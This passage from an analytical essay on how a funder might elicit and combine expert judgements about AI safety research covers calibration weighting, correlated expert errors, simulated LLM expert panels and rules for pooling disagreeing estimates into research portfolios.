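Calibration alone would reward experts for cautious, very wide ranges. The method therefore also scores informativeness, which is higher when an expert concentrates probability in a smaller part of the scale. Suppose the answers are percentages, and an expert's 90% interval covers a share w of the scale from 0 to 100. If the interval lies in the middle of the scale and the median is at its centre, the information score is

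0.9 × ln(0.9/w) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/(1 − w))

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The table compares Cora with two other experts, using a cut-off of 0.05.

| | Cora | Dev | Elif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of 90% intervals | 60 points | 10 points | 30 points |
| True values in the four ranges | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 4, 4, 0 |
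| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.002 | 0.30 |
| Information | 0.23 | 1.76 | 0.79 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.003 | 0.24 |
| Weight | 44% | 0% | 56% |

Dev gives the narrowest intervals, but six out of ten true values fall outside them, so he gets no weight. Elif gets more weight than Cora because her intervals are half as wide and still contain most of the true values. Suppose Cora then gives a safety programme a 10% chance of reaching its milestone, Dev gives it 70% and Elif gives it 20%. The plain average is 33%, but the weighted average is about 16% because it excludes Dev's estimate.

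The scores are less precise than they look. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give almost the same answers, except that one expert's median is exactly right on four questions. The method counts an exact hit as a value in the range below the median, so too many values fall in that range and this expert scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between experts who all score reasonably well. Luck also matters with so few questions. An expert whose 90% intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of missing no more than two out of ten.

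### How well the weighting works

Many experts do as badly as Dev. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. The studies covered subjects such as public health and the environment, where experts usually have more data than AI safety researchers do.

The analyst rarely learns the answers to the questions that matter, so researchers test the weighting on the seed questions, whose answers are known. They use some of these to set the weights and the rest to compare the weighted panel with a plain average. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) ran this test on 33 studies, trying every way of choosing about 80% of the seed questions to set the weights. The weighted panel had a higher combined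 score, the product of calibration and informativeness, in 26 of the studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended the test to 49 studies in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, and the weighted panel scored higher in 42.

But the weighted panel won because its distributions were narrower. Its average calibration score on the test questions was 0.43, worse than the plain average's 0.54. Cooke and colleagues consider this a small loss of calibration for much more informative answers, but whether it is acceptable depends on the decision. A funder comparing programmes A and B from the earlier example cares a great deal about the upper tail, and may prefer a wider distribution that is slightly better calibrated.

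Critics have found weaker results. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the question he had removed. The weighted panel did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage, but in a later analysis of 40 studies they did not.

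Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is unfair to the weighted panel. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast for heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, which leaves only a 32% chance for the missing tail. If the analyst removes a head instead, the panel gives that head only a 32% chance.

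This is a good reason to remove more than one question at a time, but testing on 20% of the questions has its own weakness. In a study with ten seed questions, each test uses only two, which is very few for measuring calibration, even though the researchers average the results over all 45 possible pairs. Cooke also has an interest in his method's success, although other researchers wrote the original code for these tests.

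The gain in accuracy is smaller if the funder only wants a single best estimate. Cooke and colleagues compared errors on 570 seed questions. Averaging the experts' medians typically gave errors 65% larger than using the median of the weighted panel's distribution, and 46% larger than using the median of the equally weighted panel's distribution. This implies that the equally weighted panel's errors were only about 13% larger than the weighted panel's (1.65/1.46 = 1.13). Most of the benefit came from asking for distributions and combining them before taking the median, which doesn't require seed questions. The comparison also appears to test the weights on the same questions used to set them, which would favor the weighted panel.

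Another test supports the idea that some experts are reliably better. If good scores were only luck, shuffling the answers among a panel's members should produce about as many very good and very bad experts as before. Cooke and colleagues found that the real differences between experts were much too large to be luck. Even so, weighting will not help a safety panel much if none of its members is well calibrated. In Colson and Cooke's data, weighting's advantage in the combined score was 54% when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and 14% when it was not.

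### Seed questions for safety research

As normally used, the classical model requires seed questions that ask for quantities. Hanea and Nane warn that yes-or-no questions need a different score and many more seed questions, and that an analyst should not mix the two types. Instead of asking a safety panel whether a named result will replicate within a year, an analyst can ask how large the effect will be in the replication, as a percentage of the original effect.

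Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions about future results in the same field as the questions that matter, and recommend asking them in the same form. They should also require judgement rather than memory. A panel on methods for finding hidden abilities might estimate the following quantities:

1. An independent team will repeat a named experiment on two newer models. What percentage of the original effect will it find?
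2. A laboratory will test a published detection method on 100 altered models that its developers have never seen. How many will it find?
3. A team will double the computing budget of a named method. How many more altered models will it find?
4. Of 40 safety projects that received grants last year, how many will release working code by next June?
5. Of the research teams that plan to enter a public detection contest, what percentage will submit a method?

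The third question is particularly useful because it concerns what extra resources achieve. The funder could also ask about results that its grantees have finished but not yet published, to score the experts immediately. But in a small field, some experts may have heard the result from a friend or reviewed the paper, and would look well calibrated only because they already knew the answer. The organiser should ask experts to declare such knowledge and exclude the answers of those who have it.

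Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15. Answering 15 would take each expert nearly four hours at the 15 minutes per question that SaferAI's pilot allowed. That would about double the time each expert needs to assess five research areas at three budgets. A funder may think the extra time worthwhile before dividing $100 million, but not before making a $100,000 grant.

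An expert who predicts replications well may still misjudge what a programme would achieve with five times the money, or how its success would affect other programmes. Hanea and Nane mention a couple of studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on one another.

What would have happened without a grant is the hardest part to test, but a funder could create some evidence about it. Suppose 40 applicants for small grants seem equally good and there is money for 20. The funder could choose the winners by lottery, then compare what the two groups have produced two years later. Experts would estimate the difference beforehand, for example in the number of results that an independent team manages to reproduce. With only 20 applicants in each group, the comparison would be imprecise. The difference would also shrink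 if losing applicants found money elsewhere, but that effect is part of what the funder wants to measure.

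## How much independent information a small field contains

Seed questions test experts one at a time, so they don't show how much a funder gains by asking twelve experts instead of one. Averaging the twelve answers partly cancels out mistakes that differ between experts, but it leaves a shared mistake in place, and the experts' agreement makes that mistake look well supported. Analysts call judgements correlated when their errors tend to go in the same direction.

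### Why safety researchers think alike

Experts in most fields have similar training, use the same methods, work from the same data and hear one another's opinions, as Broomell and Budescu explain in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* In AI safety these ties are unusually close. Many researchers enter through the same few fellowships, read the same papers and forum posts, and work for organisations that depend on the same funder. Junior researchers who haven't studied a question may also sensibly adopt a prominent person's opinion, but their answers then add no independent information to a panel that already includes that person.

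Experts can share an error even if they have read nothing in common. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert forms an opinion by weighing several pieces of evidence, and the correlation between those pieces is central to how strongly the experts' opinions correlate. For example, two researchers might judge the prospects of interpretability from different papers that studied the same AI model. If that model is unusually easy to interpret, both researchers will be too optimistic.

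Selection can produce agreement among experts who have never influenced one another. Suppose a new research approach has a 20% chance of working, and equal numbers of researchers put the chance at 10%, 20% and 30%. If only those who say 30% take up the approach, a panel of its specialists will unanimously tell a funder 30%, even though the average across all the researchers was right. The same thing happens to the field as a whole if people who doubt that AI is dangerous rarely go into AI safety.

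### Shared evidence and shared error

Agreement can also have a good cause. If ten researchers read about a sound experiment and change their minds, their answers become more alike and more accurate. A funder should welcome that agreement but count the experiment only once.

Suppose a programme had an even chance of success before any evidence came in, and two experts now both put the chance at 80%. If each relies on a separate experiment, each experiment has multiplied the odds by four, and together they raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If both rely on the same experiment, the right answer is still 80%. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses this kind of problem, where experts' opinions depend on one another because they share information. You can't tell from the two percentages alone which case applies, so it helps to ask each expert to list the evidence behind their answer.

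Such a list won't reveal an assumption that everyone makes without noticing. If all the experts assume that future models will reason in text people can read, and the models don't, the whole panel will overrate every method that relies on reading that text.

### The effective number of experts

A short calculation shows how much shared error reduces the value of a large panel. Suppose each of n experts makes errors with variance σ² (the average squared error, if the errors average out to zero over many questions), and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the panel's average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

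variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts, which is the number of independent experts whose average would be as precise as the panel's:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

When ρ is positive, m approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows, but never exceeds it.

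| Error correlation ρ | 5 experts | 12 experts | 59 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 12 | 59 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the correlation between experts is 0.5, twelve experts provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones. A panel of 59, the number the leaders' survey of February 2026 reported on, provides as much as 2.0.

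The usual margin of error doesn't account for correlation between experts' errors. Suppose each expert's estimate of how many altered models a detection method will find is typically off by 20, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average of 59 such estimates is typically off by about 14. But an analyst who calculates the margin of error from the spread of the answers, as if the errors were independent, will report about 2.

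Deference has a similar effect. If eight of twelve panel members repeat a ninth member's estimate, that one opinion gets three-quarters of the weight in the panel's average. Even if that opinion and the other three members' estimates are independent, the average is only as precise as that of 1.7 independent experts.

The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which describes the upper limits as "remarkably low". Clemen and Winkler also found that the value of consulting more dependent sources can level off well below the value of knowing the truth. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991), Morrison and Schmittlein explain the result geometrically and write that one more correlated expert adds "usually very little".

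### Why the correlation is hard to measure

An error is the difference between an answer and the truth, so an analyst who doesn't know the truth can't calculate the correlation between experts' errors. Comparing each answer with the panel's average instead hides the errors the experts share. If all twelve experts overestimate a method by 20 altered models, the average is also 20 too high, and every answer equals the average.

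It is easier to measure how strongly the answers themselves correlate. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages, and the average correlation between forecasters was 0.60. Other studies they cite found correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economics and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. They infer that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile.

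However, experts' answers can correlate strongly just because the experts recognise the same real differences between projects. Suppose the true values of a set of projects have four times the variance of the experts' errors. Two experts with independent errors will then give answers with a correlation of 0.8. An analyst who put 0.8 into the formula would wrongly conclude that no panel could be worth more than 1.25 independent experts, even though every expert on the panel counts as a full independent expert.

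*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) is a better guide because it compares experts' answers with known outcomes. Cooke used 40 panels from various fields, with 698 experts and 586 questions. For each answer, he calculated where the true value fell in the expert's probability distribution. If it fell at the 90th percentile, for example, the expert had guessed too low. These percentiles had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts.

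If that figure applied to the errors in a safety panel, twelve experts would provide about as much information as 2.3 independent experts, and a panel of any size would provide no more than about 2.6 independent experts would. This conversion is rough because the formula concerns errors rather than percentiles. The figure for AI safety could also be higher, because its researchers are closely connected and the questions are about events that nobody has seen.

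Cooke's experts tended to give medians that missed the true value in the same direction, but they were much less alike in whether their 90% intervals contained it. Their judgements of their own uncertainty were thus more independent than their medians, which is another reason to ask a panel for ranges as well as best guesses.

Experts whose intervals contained or missed the true value on the same questions as everyone else's tended to be the better ones in panels that were well calibrated overall, but the worse ones in badly calibrated panels. A funder who doesn't already know how good a panel is therefore learns little from its members' agreement.

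The formula requires errors to have a stable variance, but the experts' percentage errors in the same data had very long tails. Enormous new errors kept appearing, so the average did not stabilize even over about 10,000 forecasts. Returns to research probably have long tails too, so it is safer to apply the formula to the logarithms of the estimates.

A safety panel could use seed questions to estimate how correlated its experts' errors are, but not precisely. If two experts' errors on 15 questions have a correlation of 0.5, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. Averaging over the 66 pairs in a panel of twelve helps less than it seems to, because every pair has answered the same 15 questions. The estimate also may not apply to other questions. For example, experts could make independent errors about the size of a method's effect and still share an error about whether AI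 companies will use it.

The analyst could instead ask someone who knows the field to guess the correlation. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, found that correlations people stated directly varied less than correlations derived from their answers to other kinds of question. But these were correlations between quantities, and it is probably harder to judge how much colleagues share a blind spot. It seems best to try several values of ρ, so the funder can check whether the budget would change. A panel of twelve provides as much information as 3.8 independent experts if ρ is 0.2, 2.2 if it is 0.4 and 1.6 if it is 0.6.

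### Who works with whom, and who gets asked

We can at least observe some of the ties that might make experts' errors similar. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship in AI safety and in AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as discrimination by automated systems. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same field. Their figures for each field imply that the share would have been about half if people had chosen collaborators at random.

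The division may be less sharp than this suggests. Slightly more than half of these authors had both safety and ethics keywords in their records. The published percentages are consistent only if the count excludes these mixed authors or assigns each of them to one camp.

Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect safety and ethics researchers. The 1% of authors with the most collaborators lie on 58% of the shortest co-authorship chains between a safety author and an ethics author. But the figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. So most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, which would be true without any split between safety and ethics.

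Co-authorship is only indirect evidence that experts share errors, since co-authors may disagree and people who have never published together may share a false assumption. The study also leaves out preprints, where a lot of safety research first appears. The study still shows which experts a funder is likely to miss by asking safety researchers for recommendations. The IAPS survey had this gap, with too few raters to rank any area in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy.

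Opinions on different questions about AI also tend to be correlated. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers, about 10% of those he contacted. People who thought catastrophic risks are overstated also tended to think future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and that we can always turn them off if they behave badly. Others thought advanced systems would develop a drive to preserve themselves, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophes.

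The beliefs in these bundles are only loosely linked, since Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25. Even so, a panel's agreement on five linked questions gives an analyst less information than agreement on five independent ones.

On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. But safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and most had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship as Field. Their similar views may reflect that fellowship as much as their profession.

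One critic made a stronger objection of this kind to the leaders' survey, whose respondents favoured more work on takeover by people using AI. The critic argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, pointed them to memos in which prominent people called for more work on such takeovers, and then presented their answers as what leaders think. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

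An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. This is a fair reply to the complaint about influence but doesn't address the one about selection. The organiser accepted that an event on existential risk attracts people who already worry about it.

The effect on the answers could be large. The middle half of the leaders expected AGI between 2031 and 2036. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of the dates for the full automation of human work ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The definitions differ, and the surveys were more than two years apart, but the leaders' narrow range probably partly reflects who took part.

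Another commenter suggested testing diversity by asking whether the organisers invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each school of thought, such as academic machine learning or the campaign to pause AI development. This is a better test than counting employers, because people at ten organisations can all hold the same opinion.

### When discussion helps

Experiments on group estimates suggest that the effect of discussion depends on how people influence one another. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students to estimate geographical facts and crime statistics several times. Some could see other people's answers between rounds. Their estimates moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group became no more accurate.

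Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reported a more encouraging result in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. When people saw the answers of a few others and everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average became more accurate. The people furthest from the truth tended to revise their answers most. When one person was connected to everybody, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not this improved the average.

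Discussion can improve estimates more than exchanging numbers does. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a live audience of more than 5,000 people general-knowledge questions. People answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

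Unlike the returns to safety research, these questions had known answers that many people could partly work out. AI safety also has a few people whom everyone reads and one funder that most organisations depend on, so its discussions may resemble the network with one person at the centre.

A discussion that makes experts' errors more alike can still be worthwhile if it also makes them smaller. Suppose twelve experts are typically off by 20 altered models, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. A discussion reduces the typical error to 15 but raises the correlation to 0.6. The effective number of experts falls from 2.8 to 1.6, but the average of their estimates is almost exactly as accurate as before, with a typical error of about 12. The effective number shows how much the panel gains from its size, so a funder shouldn't try to maximise it for its own sake.

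### Private answers and recruitment by group

The organiser should collect private answers to every question before the group starts talking, to avoid the kind of drift seen in SaferAI's pilot. This takes almost no extra effort, and both IDEA and the Sheffield framework require it. But it only prevents errors that would have arisen in the meeting, not those the experts share because they have read the same papers for years.

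Recruiting from separate groups addresses this problem more directly. Suppose the errors of two experts have a correlation of 0.5 if they come from the same group and 0.1 if they come from different groups.

| Panel | Effective number of experts |
|---|---|
| 12 from one group | 1.8 |
| 59 from one group | 2.0 |
| 1 from each of two groups | 1.8 |
| 6 from each of two groups | 2.9 |
| 3 from each of four groups | 4.1 |

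Two experts from different groups provide almost as much information as twelve from the same group. But this benefit depends on the groups being different. If the correlation between groups is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the panel drawn from four groups provides only as much information as 2.6 independent experts.

An organiser could sort candidates by funder, employer and place of training, and ask them a few questions like Field's about how dangerous they think AI is and why. The questions are needed because people's opinions don't always match their formal ties. Someone who left a safety organisation because they disagreed with its approach may add more independent information than someone from a distant university who has adopted that approach.

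### Outsiders and trained forecasters

The most independent people may be those outside the field. Sceptics object that outsiders are independent only because they know less. Field's survey gives this objection some support, since the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research, and people can't have good reasons for rejecting arguments they have never encountered. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

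This doesn't show that the better-informed respondents were right. Reading the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry may also be more likely to read them.

Outsiders can add more information than the objection suggests. Suppose the funder adds one outsider whose errors are unrelated to the panel's, and weights the outsider's answer by its precision. If the outsider's typical error is k times an insider's, the effective number of experts rises by 1/k². An outsider whose errors are twice as large therefore adds 0.25 effective experts to a panel of twelve insiders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Another 47 insiders would add only 0.12, about as much as one outsider whose errors are nearly three times as large as an insider's.

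The weighting is essential because if the analyst gave that first outsider as much influence as the whole panel, the combined estimate would be less precise than a single insider's. Outsiders can also share errors, so a hundred people who know AI safety only from the same news stories would add little more information than one of them.

Outsiders are worth using for questions on which k is small. Someone who has studied how other industries adopted security standards may be as good as a safety researcher at predicting whether AI companies will adopt a detection method, but probably not at predicting how many altered models it will find. Trained forecasters know about base rates and common mistakes in reasoning, but they usually learn about a technical subject from what its specialists have written, so their errors may be less independent than their backgrounds suggest. Having them question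 the experts, as SaferAI did, uses their skill without relying on their knowledge of the subject.

### Asking experts to predict one another's answers

An analyst can sometimes remove the double counting of shared evidence by asking a second question: what will the other experts say on average?

Suppose nine experts have all read a report that suggests a method will find 40 altered models. Each also has some private experience, and these experiences suggest 20 on average. Each expert gives the report and their own experience equal weight, so the average answer is 30. But this counts the report nine times. If the report and each of the nine experiences are equally reliable, the best estimate is

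(40 + 9 × 20) / 10 = 22

The analyst doesn't know the 40 or the 20, but can recover them from the predictions. An expert whose own answer is x will also have x as a best guess of what other people's experience suggests, and so predicts that the others will give an average answer of (40 + x)/2. The average prediction is 35. This is halfway between the report's figure and the average answer of 30, so the report's figure must be 40. The average answer is halfway between the report's figure and the average figure suggested by the experts' experience, so the latter must be 20.

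Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use a related idea for yes-or-no questions in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who correctly say no also expect many others to say yes. The correct answer, "no", therefore gets more votes than people predicted.

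With nine safety researchers, the method would be fragile. The analyst has to estimate how much weight the experts gave to the shared evidence, and experts may be bad at guessing what their colleagues think. The method also can't remove an error that runs through the experts' private experiences. If all nine have worked only with small models, and large models behave differently, the calculation moves the estimate further towards their shared mistake.

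### Panels of language models

Researchers can cheaply run hundreds of simulated experts, so independence matters even more for them. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) built panels in which one language model played five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a security compliance officer. In studies with several rounds, the same model also acted as a mediator, summarising the answers between rounds.

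To test accuracy, they asked the panels to predict how well various AI agents had done on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. The predictions from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true results and were off by about 5 percentage points on average. Without the names and descriptions of the agents and tasks, the predictions were of little use. The panels were predicting quantities that had already been measured, and their briefing included closely related results, so their success doesn't show that they could estimate the returns to a research programme.

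When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's larger study, the first answers of two experts simulated by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while those of the same expert simulated by different models differed by 4.8 points. After the mediator's summary, the difference within a model fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. A panel of five simulated experts on one model is therefore close to a single opinion, and adding a second model increases diversity more than adding more experts.

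Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. SaferAI's ransomware briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. Experts had to estimate how the amount paid would change as criminals got better AI. With each of the two models, four of the five simulated experts started from $165,000, the product of the two figures, instead of $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median, so the humans had probably read the original question correctly.

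The models also produced similar estimates in a repeat of an older study of melting ice sheets. For the high-warming case in 2050, both estimated a sea level rise of about 65 millimetres, compared with the human experts' 120. Nobody yet knows which estimate is closer, but if the humans are right, both models have made almost the same error.

None of this measures the correlation between the models' errors. The cybersecurity tests would be a good place to measure it, because the true results are available. For safety research, the analyst would also need to know how closely the models' errors match those of human researchers, whose papers and forum posts are probably in the training data. Newer models may well be more accurate, but they could also become more alike if companies train them on the same material.

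A simulated panel may be most useful before the human panel meets. If several models misread a question in the same way, the organiser can reword it before taking up a month of the experts' time.

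## Whether to average disagreeing experts or to diversify

Suppose three experts give a safety programme a 2%, a 5% and a 40% chance of success, and a thorough discussion doesn't bring their estimates closer. An analyst who wants a single number has to pool the three estimates, and the usual rules for pooling give very different results.

| Rule | Calculation | Pooled chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (2% + 5% + 40%) / 3 | 15.7% |
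| Median | The middle answer | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Odds of (0.0204 × 0.0526 × 0.667)^(1/3) = 0.0895 | 8.2% |

The odds in the last row are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Dividing the pooled odds, 0.0895, by 1.0895 converts them back into a probability.

Whether to make the grant can depend on the rule. If success would be worth 100 units and the same money would produce 10 units elsewhere, the funder should make the grant under the mean but not under the other two rules.

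### What each rule assumes

The mean is the right answer if exactly one of the experts is right and the funder has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone in this position, who knows nothing about a subject and hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another. The paper argues for the mean, 5.5%, over the popular geometric mean of odds, which gives 3.2%.

The geometric mean makes more sense if each expert has already weighed all the evidence, including the others' arguments. It has also scored slightly better than the mean on large sets of forecasting questions. Another attraction is that it gives the same result whether the analyst updates on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose a pilot study comes out well, and all three experts agree that this multiplies the odds of success by four. With the geometric mean, the pooled chance rises to 26% either way.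 With the mean, it rises to 33% if the experts update first and 43% if the analyst pools first. The 43% is higher because updating the pooled answer also shifts weight towards the optimist, who was the most likely to expect a good pilot.

But the geometric mean gives a lot of influence to anyone who is very confident of failure. If the first expert had said 0.0002% instead of 2%, the arithmetic mean would hardly have changed (15.0%), but the geometric mean would have dropped to 0.4%. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero and so vetoes the grant, and few people know enough about a research programme to be given a veto.

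Using the median amounts to treating extreme answers as probable mistakes, which gives some protection against careless experts and the applicant's friends. If one friend on a panel of three says 30% and the other two experts say 0%, the mean reaches the 10% bar, but the median stays at 0%. However, the median in the earlier example would be 5% whether the optimist said 6% or 99%, so a funder who uses it will rarely back a high-risk project that only one expert believes in.

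No rule is right for every purpose, because the funder may care about something other than the probability. Suppose the funder will pay for one attempt after another until one succeeds, and each attempt has the same unknown chance. The experts' answers imply that this will take 50, 20 or 2.5 attempts on average. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the funder should budget for about 24 attempts. An analyst who first averaged the probabilities and then calculated 1/0.157 would budget for about six.

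The same problem arises with ranges. Suppose one expert's 90% interval for a programme's value is 1 to 9 units, another's is 10 to 90, and both distributions are lognormal. Mixing the two distributions in equal parts gives a mean of about 21 units. The geometric version gives a single-peaked distribution with a mean of about 12 and a median of 9.5, which lies outside both experts' intervals. It is no wider on the logarithmic scale than either expert's own distribution, so it doesn't show that they disagreed.

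### One distribution or several

Some decision analysts think the funder should form one distribution and choose the budget with the highest expected benefit. Their best argument is that a funder can't avoid weighting the experts. A funder who accepts the grant above is acting as if the optimist had at least an 18% chance of being right, assuming the other two are equally credible. It seems better to state that weight and let people dispute it.

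Others think disagreement is informative, and that a funder should look for portfolios that do well under several experts' beliefs. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the philosophical literature, covers a related approach in which the group's opinion is a set of probabilities instead of a single probability.

Averaging experts' estimates can hide the risk that a whole portfolio fails. Suppose the same three experts give their 2%, 5% and 40% chances of success to each of 20 programmes, and that the programmes' results are independent if you know which expert is right. An analyst who treats each programme as an independent 15.7% chance will calculate a 3% risk that all 20 fail. The true risk is 34%, because if either pessimist is right, every programme has a low chance of success.

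Supporters of a single distribution can accept this. The analyst should calculate the portfolio's result under each expert's beliefs and then average the results, which gives the 34%. Whether the analyst should average even the results remains in dispute.

### The energy surveys again

In *Too early to pick winners*, Anadon, Baker and colleagues (2014) compared three teams' elicitations and also pooled them with equal weights. The teams were at Harvard, the University of Massachusetts (UMass) and FEEM, an Italian research institute. Between 2009 and 2011, 114 experts estimated how far public research would lower the cost of five technologies by 2030. The table ranks the technologies by the largest median percentage fall in cost from a one-step increase in funding.

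| Technology | Pooled | FEEM | Harvard | UMass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture and storage | 1 | Not asked | 1 | 2 |
| Nuclear power | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Solar panels | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Electricity from biomass | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Biofuels | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

In the pooled column alone, nuclear power looks like a fairly safe second choice, but it came first in one survey and last in another.

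Some of this disagreement may come from differences in the surveys' questions. For carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from power plants, "low" funding meant about $13 million a year in the UMass survey and $1.1 billion in Harvard's. But experts who answered the same questions also disagreed. For solar panels at high funding, differences between experts accounted for 17% of the variance in FEEM's survey of mostly European experts and 81% in Harvard's survey of American experts.

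Anadon and colleagues concluded that no technology stood out, that a broad portfolio might be best, and that governments should keep their options open. The abstract of the later journal version, *Expert Views — and Disagreements — About the Potential of Energy Technology R&D* (Diaz Anadon, Baker and colleagues, 2016), is more cautious. In it, they no longer recommend a broad portfolio, and they ask policymakers to combine the cost estimates with an analysis of the wider economy.

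Disagreement among experts is not by itself a reason to diversify. Suppose one expert thinks a dollar produces 3 units of benefit if spent on programme A and 1 if spent on B, while another thinks it produces 1 on A and 2 on B. The average estimates are 2 for A and 1.5 for B. If returns don't diminish, a funder who maximises expected benefit should give everything to A.

Diminishing returns are a better reason to diversify, and Anadon and colleagues found signs of them for almost all the technologies. They can lead a funder to diversify without any special rule for disagreement. Baker and Solak (2011) found that the best energy research portfolio under a fixed budget was highly diversified.

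### Discarding portfolios without weighting the experts

A funder can rule out some portfolios without deciding which experts to believe. One portfolio belief-dominates another if every expert expects the first to do at least as well and at least one expects it to do better.

For example, a funder might have $30 million to divide among three programmes, each with the logarithmic return curve used earlier, k × ln(1 + x/10). The three experts put k at 6, 5 and 2 for monitoring AI agents and at 1, 2 and 9 for a new theoretical approach. All of them put it at 1 for more work on human feedback.

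| Portfolio | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All monitoring | 8.3 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Half monitoring, half theory | 6.4 | 6.4 | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| All theory | 1.4 | 2.8 | 12.5 | 5.5 |
| Half monitoring, half feedback | 6.4 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| A third for each programme | 5.5 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 6.5 |

All three experts prefer monitoring alone to monitoring plus feedback, so the funder can discard the mixture. They also prefer the two-way split to the three-way one, so spreading money as widely as possible to be safe is a mistake whichever expert is right.

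Belief dominance rules out none of the other three portfolios, so it can't be used to choose among them. The two-way split has the highest average of the three. The two methods are compatible because, if every expert has some weight, belief dominance never discards the portfolio with the highest average.

### From 243 energy portfolios to 13

Baker, Bosetti and Salo (2020), in *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, applied belief dominance to the three energy elicitations. Low, medium or high funding for each of five technologies gives 3⁵ = 243 portfolios. For each portfolio, they used GCAM, a model of energy and the climate, to estimate the expected cost of limiting warming to about 2°C. They added the research spending, multiplied by four because a dollar of public research may cost society more than a dollar.

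Only 13 portfolios remained. The next table compares four of them, using the costs that Baker and colleagues published. Each of the last three columns uses one team's expert estimates to show how much more a portfolio would cost than the best one.

| Best portfolio under | Research per year | Harvard | FEEM | UMass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass's beliefs | $47 million | $1.3 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $0 |
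| Equal weights for the three teams | $59 million | $0.5 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| Smallest worst-case regret | $78 million | $0.2 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| Harvard's or FEEM's beliefs | $239 million | $0 | $0 | $4.9 trillion |

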